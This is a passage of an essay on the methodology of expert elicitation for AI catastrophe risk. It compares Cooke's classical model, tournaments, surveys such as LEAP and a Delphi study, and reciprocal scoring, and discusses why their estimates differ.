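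This is strong evidence against pure luck, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the results in about a fifth of the panels. Scrambling reproduced the worst experts' scores less easily than the best experts'. A short record may therefore be better for spotting someone who is badly overconfident than for deciding which of two good experts deserves more weight. The test covers only seed questions that experts answered for the same study, so it can't show that the differences extend to the target questions.

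Hanea and colleagues looked for such differences in a forecasting tournament, where the events did resolve. They grouped the previous year's best participants together without telling them. This group did better than the others in each year they tried it, and Cooke's weights improved its forecasts slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. Discussion also seemed to help, as most participants who revised their estimates afterwards moved closer to what happened. But there was no control group that revised its estimates without discussion.

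### The sea-level dispute

In 2013 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. In 2015 Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal pooled the same experts' answers in another way and got a different result, which they called a consensus distribution.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that the new method amounted to averaging the experts' percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. A linear pool would put half the probability near each expert's range.

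Averaging percentiles gives a narrower distribution than a linear pool, which is too wide when the experts are well calibrated. Lichtendahl and two colleagues recommended the method in 2013. But most experts give ranges that are too narrow, and averaging percentiles does not widen them. Bamber and colleagues tested the method on the seed questions of 33 studies, and its calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 of them.

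They also objected that de Vries and van de Wal had not defined the "level of consensus" they wanted to preserve. The two sides may have had different aims. Bamber and colleagues wanted to emphasise the experts who did well on the seed questions, while equal weights, as they put it, represent everyone's views equally. Averaging percentiles serves neither purpose well, because it can hide a split in the panel.

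The reply is convincing about averaging percentiles, but it doesn't show that performance weights were the best choice for this panel. Colson and Cooke tested both performance and equal weights on the ice-sheet study. When they set and tested the weights on the same seed questions, the performance-weighted score was about two and a half times the equal-weighted one. When they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, the performance-weighted score was 12% lower than the equal-weighted one.

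### Selecting forecasters by tournament record

A tournament can test people on many more questions than a classical-model study. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five university-based teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical, economic and military events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, chose its superforecasters from more than 3,000 people by their scores. Colson and Cooke point out that this effectively gave the other 98% a weight of zero. Hanea and colleagues cite the project as evidence that past performance predicts future performance on similar questions.

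People often make the stronger claim that superforecasters are more accurate than experts. In the main comparison, the project's pooled forecasts were more accurate than those of US intelligence analysts. But the researchers had pooled the project's forecasts with a statistical algorithm and the analysts' forecasts with a prediction market that had little trading. (In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the pooled probability.) When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they were about as accurate as the analysts.

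Pooling alone can make a noticeable difference, as the test of formulas on Metaculus questions showed. Comparing pooled superforecasters with individual experts would be even less fair, since averaging improves the forecasts of unskilled groups too.

The tournament therefore provides good evidence that past scores help identify better forecasters, but much weaker evidence that skilled generalists beat specialists when analysts pool both groups' forecasts in the same way.

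Tournaments also measure skill differently from the classical model. Cooke imagines two people who each forecast rain on 1,000 days. Each gives a 5% chance on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first person is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.17. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. These forecasts are badly calibrated but have a better Brier score, 0.08.

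Cooke uses this example to argue against choosing experts by adding up scores for individual questions. But the second forecaster is much more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and an analyst who knew the record could correct the stated probabilities. Which expert counts as better can therefore depend on the choice of score.

### Do seed questions predict skill on the target?

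Performance weighting helps only if the experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target question. Cooke and Goossens call this the key question about seed variables, and their cases show that whether it holds depends on the questions asked.

A study of Dutch property used published indices of office rents as seed questions and the rents of an investment firm's own buildings as targets. The analysts obtained the actual rents a year later. The performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.82 on the indices and actual rents together, compared with 0.005 for the equal-weighted pool. This result is encouraging, but the indices had also helped set the weights, and the equal-weighted medians were slightly closer to the truth.

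A study of space debris went less well. To weight experts' forecasts of debris over the next ten years, the analysts asked them how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers had varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens concluded that the seed questions were a poor choice. They also cite evidence that skill on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict skill in an expert's own field.

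Experts who do well on seed questions may not do well on the target questions, even when the two are closely related. In a study of Dutch flood defences, the seed questions compared predicted and measured water levels about two metres above the baseline, while the target questions concerned levels above 3.5 metres. An expert who understands ordinary high water well might still misjudge an extreme flood.

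Cooke argues that, at worst, experts with good seed scores should do no better on other questions than randomly chosen experts. But a few randomly chosen experts are usually less accurate than the whole panel. Suppose ten experts are equally good at forecasting the target, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average of all ten has a typical error of 3.2 years. If an analyst uses only two of them, chosen by their scores on irrelevant seed questions, the typical error rises to 7.1 years, and with only one it is 10 years. The loss is smaller if the experts' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is 7.4 years for all ten and 10 years for one.

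An analyst estimating the risk of AI catastrophe might use questions about AI that resolve soon as seed questions, but would need a reason to think that skill at answering them carries over to forecasting a catastrophe. Cooke and Goossens advise analysts who can't find relevant seed questions to give up on rational consensus and adopt another goal, such as a census of expert views.

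## Whose opinion do surveys on AI risk and timelines represent?

Cooke and Goossens advise analysts without relevant seed questions to take a census of expert views, and most surveys on AI risk already resemble one. But the organisers of these surveys have chosen very different populations and worded their questions differently. Changing the wording can affect the answers as much as changing the respondents.

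### Authors of AI research

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the two later rounds. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences. In 2023 the organisers added three conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people responded. They had invited about 20,000, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven replied.

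The organisers asked in two ways when machines would match people at everything. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which is a linear opinion pool. In the 2023 survey, the pooled probability reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job.

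The form of the answer also mattered. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought the milestone was 50% likely to happen, while others gave the probability that it would happen within a set time, such as 20 years.

| Question in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondent names the year | 17 |
| Every task, respondent gives probabilities for set dates | 34 |
| Every task, both forms combined | 24 |
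| Every occupation, both forms combined | 93 |

The organisers assigned the versions of the questions at random, so the differences in the answers come from the questions and not from who answered them. If the researchers had a settled view of when machines will match people, changing the question would hardly affect their answers. A seismic team would have shown each expert the conflicting answers and asked for an explanation.

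A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. The confidence interval around the pooled curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues explain that this was because they had measured the average more precisely, not because respondents had converged. The average can also go out of date quickly. The pooled estimate of when AI will be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that even that year's answers are mainly of historical interest.

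Wording had a smaller effect on answers about extinction. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page on a prediction market, reproduces one version of the question. Respondents assumed that machines would someday be able to do every task, then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Other respondents gave a single probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

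Survey respondents may have been more worried than the field as a whole. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had declined to take part because many of the questions assumed an "existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate researchers' concern. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias in observable characteristics less likely, but the organisers didn't know the opinions of people who never answered.

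A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI. The team's account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already causing harm. The team valued the answers as evidence of what researchers currently think, not as predictions.

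Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy, and we can't infer a probability of catastrophe from it, because one researcher might want a slowdown over a 1% chance while another might oppose one despite a 20% chance.

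### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track the same people's forecasts for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They listed about 4,000 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, of whom 280 completed at least one of the first three surveys. Referrals and other additions brought the number of experts to 339. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

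Participants receive background data and precise rules for how each question will resolve, and they explain their forecasts in writing. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

Participation still depended on people's views and jobs. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to direct resources to where they do the most good, and many of them work on catastrophic risks. Murphy and colleagues counted anyone who works on AI safety as having ties to the movement. People with such ties made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. These figures imply that people with ties to the movement were about 2.4 times as likely as others to take part, and that lab employees were less than half as likely.

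Murphy and colleagues correct for this with weights. For example, if a group makes up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees, each member counts half as much. The weights barely changed the results of the first three surveys. But those surveys were about AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption, and ties to effective altruism may matter more for questions about catastrophe. The weights also can't correct the results if the lab employees who reply hold different views from those who don't.

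The stated goal is "a clear summary of expert views", which means representing the community's opinion. The institute usually reports the median forecast and the spread around it. For instance, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while a quarter of experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. Where experts gave ranges, Murphy and colleagues also combined their distributions. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the central estimates alone would leave out much of it. Murphy and colleagues add that their pooled distribution is not necessarily the most accurate one.

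In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, as does the superforecasters' 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. The overall probability is therefore only 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% around 2057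 if it rises steadily between those dates.

### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts this way between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, so the panel is a sample of AI risk specialists rather than of AI researchers in general.

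The organisers invited 826 people, whom they found in a database or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The other participants came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves, so nobody can calculate an overall response rate.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The organisers averaged the answers, and 18 risks had an average probability of catastrophic harm of at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

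### Why the Delphi and LEAP estimates differ

The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%, and even a 10% risk is more than 30 times as high. Both panels looked ahead to 2030 and answered less than a year apart.

Much of the gap comes from how catastrophe is defined. LEAP counts only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. The Delphi study set the threshold at a million deaths, and also counted events that killed nobody if they caused $100 billion in losses or severe damage of several other kinds. The rubric published by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, includes the collapse of democracy worldwide and a total surveillance state.

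Experts could also have counted losses generously. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a comment that treats the lost earnings of unemployed graphic designers as damage even if society gains overall. On that reasoning, if two million people who each earn $50,000 a year are out of work for a year, the loss is $100 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the LEAP panel about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031. Changing the definition therefore raises the same panel's estimate roughly fiftyfold, with only about a year's difference in the deadline.

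LEAP's threshold of fifty deaths is far lower than the Delphi study's million, so the LEAP experts would presumably give less than 16% to a catastrophe as the Delphi study defines it, with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The definition could still account for most of the gap, but probably not all of it. LEAP's 16% covers every way AI might cause such an event, whereas the Delphi panel gave 21.5% to just one of 24 risks. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, there would be an 85% chance of at least one. The Delphi organisers warn against this calculation because catastrophes are likely to be correlated, but the chance of at least one can't be lower than the 21.5% given to a single risk.

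Pooling may explain another part of the gap, because the Delphi organisers reported means while LEAP's figures are medians. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean answer on extinction was about three times the median. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, the median for dangerous capabilities would be around 7%.

The two panels also made different assumptions about policy. For the Delphi figures, the experts assumed that governments and companies would add no new safeguards. When they instead assumed practical and affordable ones, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. LEAP's experts could allow for any response they expected, and some of them thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. These different assumptions might account for a factor of up to about two in the gap between the panels' estimates.

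The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. An expert who divided the 100 points evenly among the five levels would put 20% on catastrophe without any particular reason to expect one. Even with new safeguards, all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, received at least 5%. That looks suspiciously high, although nobody has tested how the same experts would answer a simple yes-or-no question.

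The effect of who is sampled is the hardest to estimate. The Delphi organisers acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be unusually concerned, particularly about their own specialities. LEAP found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, but those categories don't separate people who work on AI risk from people who don't, so the choice of experts may still matter. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned and sceptical groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 100.

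The definition is the best-supported explanation, because changing it within LEAP produces a difference of about the right size. It is also the detail readers are most likely to miss. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions", although the experts' answers could refer to financial losses or lost freedoms.

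The study's publications also present its figures both as expert opinion and as forecasts. The article says that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". But MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the risks have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes, and compares 10% with the level that risk regulators would consider intolerable. That comparison requires an accurate forecast, and an average of specialists' beliefs may not be one.

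### Who is the informed community?

Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe requires several kinds of knowledge. For example, the risk of a pandemic from a virus designed with AI depends on what help AI systems can give, whether anyone with the means would want to use that help, and how well health services could contain an outbreak. Machine-learning researchers, intelligence analysts and epidemiologists each know about one part of this, and few people know about all of it.

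Machine-learning authors are numerous and understand the technology. Most presumably didn't enter the field because of their views on catastrophe, so as a group they are less selected for concern about AI risk than safety researchers. But their careers depend on AI, and Grace and colleagues caution that they may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's future.

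Safety researchers know the arguments about catastrophe best, but many chose this work because they already thought the danger was serious. Their high estimates might reflect what they have learned, or the concern that brought them to the subject. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations. Safety researchers also have a professional interest in other people taking the risk seriously.

Company staff can see systems that nobody outside has used, though confidentiality limits what they can tell a panel. Their salaries and shares could also bias their answers in either direction, since low estimates of risk might help a company avoid regulation, while high expectations of AI attract investors. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of top labs predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the study's panel predicts. Company leaders don't always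 give low estimates of risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement shows that many insiders are concerned, but not what share of them, because colleagues who disagreed didn't sign.

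Superforecasters have strong forecasting records and usually little personal stake in the answer, but they know less about the technology than the experts do. The two groups mostly agreed on LEAP's questions. This makes it less likely that the experts' answers merely reflect their professional interests, although both groups may have relied on the same published arguments. An analyst has good reason to include superforecasters if the aim is accuracy, but less reason if the aim is to represent the technical community, since superforecasters don't belong to it.

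Specialists in a threatened domain know how a disaster might unfold there. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology worked with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, to survey 111 national security practitioners. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, also from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that some 61% of respondents thought the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or exceeded their threshold for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Each respondent used their own threshold, so we can't infer from the result what probability they had in mind.

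The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was 0.47% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with 0.3% and 2% for LEAP's experts. Such forecasts might improve a pooled estimate if the aim is accuracy, but they don't belong in one meant to represent the opinion of human experts.

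When opinion is split, the choice of population can determine the result. Suppose one group puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.12%, as in the adversarial collaboration. The mean is about 2% if the concerned group makes up a tenth of the panel and about 10% if it makes up half. The median is 0.12% while the concerned group is a minority and 20% once it is a majority. LEAP gives equal weight to computer science, economics, industry and policy, which is a reasonable choice but not one that the facts require.

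The definition of an informed community used in seismic hazard analysis suggests a better test of membership than job titles. To pass, people must know the relevant evidence and be able to fairly assess interpretations they reject. Some machine-learning authors would fail because they have never studied the arguments about catastrophe, and some safety researchers would fail because they can't fairly assess a sceptic's case. People from any of these groups could pass, but most would first have to learn from the others.

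### How informed were the respondents?

The surveys differ in how far they brought their respondents towards that position.

| Survey | Common evidence | Opposing arguments | Estimates of others' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Definitions of the milestones | None from other respondents | No |
| University College London | None | None | No |
| LEAP | Background data and resolution rules | Available when the institute publishes results | On some questions |
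| Delphi study | Definitions and other experts' ratings | Other experts' written reasons, between rounds | No |

The AI Impacts and University College London surveys are raw polls, with the added problems of wording and self-selection.

LEAP's respondents are better prepared, and because the panel is permanent, they can revise their views as they see each other's forecasts and reasons. But they don't have to answer one another's objections, so an economist and a safety researcher could stay on the panel for years without either having to explain why the other is wrong.

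In some LEAP questions, panellists predict what other panellists will say, which resembles the second stage of a seismic elicitation. The institute misreported the result of one, in which participants forecast how panellists in 2030 would classify AI progress. Murphy and colleagues first described the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which the institute later corrected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's launch post. The average expert had expected 23% of panellists to say that progress was rapid. That is a different claim, since someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. These questions also concern what a few hundred panellists will say in future, not what a whole informed field would think now.

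The Delphi study came closest to an informed exchange, because experts read each other's reasons twice before giving their final ratings. But the exchange was in writing, and the organisers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. By the end, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

The experts could also answer from their own positions, whereas a seismic evaluator has to set a personal position aside and represent the range of defensible ones. A specialist in AI-enabled weapons, for example, rated the risk from those weapons, usually alongside others who had chosen the same subject. The organisers then averaged the ratings. A seismic integrator would have had to judge whether the result represented the field and defend it to reviewers.

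## Can the accuracy of AI catastrophe estimates be checked?

Pooling estimates for accuracy requires scoring past forecasts, but a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback arrives slowly and good early indicators of distant outcomes are hard to find. Researchers have therefore tried to check forecasters indirectly, by scoring them on questions that resolve sooner, scoring them on how well they predict each other's forecasts, or turning to AI systems with good forecasting records.

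### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. In the first of four stages, participants forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups for discussion, and later the two groups tried to persuade each other.

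According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also tried bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and predicting other participants' forecasts well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimates for all threats combined. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

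| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups differed most on AI, in percentage points, and least on nuclear war. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, about five times their figure for nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the answers may partly reflect a general outlook on danger, not just knowledge of AI.

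The experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the announcement added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find the lack of persuasion puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them. In support of the second explanation, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

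### What the resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. The resolved AI questions included four on progress: the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the MMLU benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, the QuALITY benchmark of questions about long texts, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

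| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave what happened between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes probably have the same explanation, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. If so, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single question, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the four ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

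The experts did worse on climate technology. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but the evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm is weak, and it didn't beat trend extrapolation. These results suggest caution in scoring forecasts of catastrophe, because an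 algorithm that always predicts no change would score perfectly every year until a catastrophe happened.

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of the risk from AI. This makes a strong link unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one. With at most 169 participants, a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction could easily go undetected, and the noise in scores from only 38 questions would hide a somewhat stronger one.

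### Why near-term questions settle so little

A near-term question can help decide between two views of AI risk only if people who hold those views answer it differently. In the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a finding quoted in the comments on the announcement. If a worried forecaster and a sceptic both give a milestone a 30% chance, they will earn the same score whether or not it happens.

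Where people disagreed about AI progress, the outcome has some bearing on the risk of catastrophe. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If a forecaster accepts both figures and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40% after the Olympiad result, their overall estimate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. This change is small compared with the gaps between forecasters, who disagree mainly about what advanced AI would do once it exists.

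Other evidence confirms the pattern on AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 on forecasts of AI benchmarks. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and they were still doing so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Forecasts by the Metaculus crowd and by Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

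*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that analysts can learn which kinds of forecaster to weight more heavily on distant questions. This applies Cooke's idea of seed questions to AI. It should improve forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone, since they require much the same skill. But the tournament's near-zero correlations don't support using such scores to weight estimates of catastrophe.

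The next large set of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The LEAP panel's many forecasts for 2030 can be checked then too. The results will at least show whether people who forecast well over two years also do so over eight.

Near-term scores also barely test how well people estimate very small probabilities, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.001%. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who answered extinction questions as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters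 are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could change an estimate tenfold.

### Good forecasters who disagree tenfold

Forecasters with good records have given very different estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, so a good record alone can't show which estimate is right. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters known for its success in tournaments, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, would take over by 2100. The comparable figure on Metaculus was 2% to 2.5%. According to a comment on the tournament's announcement, Samotsvety and Metaculus both stood out in a public forecasting contest, so neither estimate can be dismissed for lack of a good record.

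Some of the gap comes from differences between the questions. An AI takeover could happen without killing anyone, and Samotsvety's figure assumed that no other catastrophe came first. But nobody has shown that these differences explain a factor of ten.

The two track records give an analyst little basis for choosing one number. The mean of 25% and 2.25% is about 14%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 8%. To improve on these averages, the analyst would have to know which group's skill extends to this question, and both groups earned their reputations on questions about elections, wars and economies a year or so ahead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) likewise describes excellent forecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

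Tournament organisers write down the possible outcomes in advance, while a person estimating distant risks has to think of them. When Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of many possible causes of catastrophe, causes that its members had failed to think of turned out to be among the most likely, even though they had tried to list everything. A good score on well-defined questions doesn't show how well someone estimates the risk from causes missing from their list.

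### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring replaces the unknown outcome with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. The organisers can pay the prizes as soon as everyone has answered.

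The method relies on the truth being the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the work honestly, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the others can win only by doing the work too.

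The same paper gives a more general model. Write *f* for a person's forecast, *θ* for the truth and *m* for the average forecast of the others. Apart from the cost of effort, the person's satisfaction is

−α(*f* − *θ*)² − π(*f* − *m*)²

where α is how much they care about the truth and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. The best forecast is then a weighted average:

*f* = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected value of *m*) / (α + π)

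If everyone's information is unbiased, a person's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about *m*, so they report it. A larger prize then encourages more work without distorting the answer.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to a group that could win $100 for accuracy, a group that could win $100 for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a control group with no incentive to be accurate. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

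| Condition | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No incentive for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for central forecasts. It was slightly worse for whole distributions, a statistically significant difference. The 17 superforecasters had a median of −0.87 on the central-forecast measure, so the people trying to match them had a good target.

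In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies, or combinations of policies, would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues think have held up well. But nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't adopt, so the study shows only that the method produces plausible agreement. The evidence that it produces accuracy comes from questions with a four-week horizon.

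### Why it may reward conformity

The model's result depends on the information being unbiased. If everyone's information is off by the same amount, their forecasts will match and they will all collect the prize. The ten builders would do very well under reciprocal scoring because each would predict that the others will say about seven weeks, even though the kitchen would take ten and a half.

A forecaster who sees the bias has a reason not to reveal it. Suppose the forecaster believes that the risk of AI catastrophe is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If the prize matters four times as much to them as the truth (α = 1, π = 4), the best answer in the model is 4.8%. A larger prize moves the best answer closer to 1%.

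Karger and colleagues are aware of this problem and reply that forecasters with strong records have been well calibrated on many subjects, so assuming they are biased is a poor strategy. That reply is weak for AI progress, because superforecasters have repeatedly erred in the same direction on that subject.

Private information raises a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article should ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. This works for articles, but an employee who has seen an unreleased AI system may be forbidden to describe it to a team.

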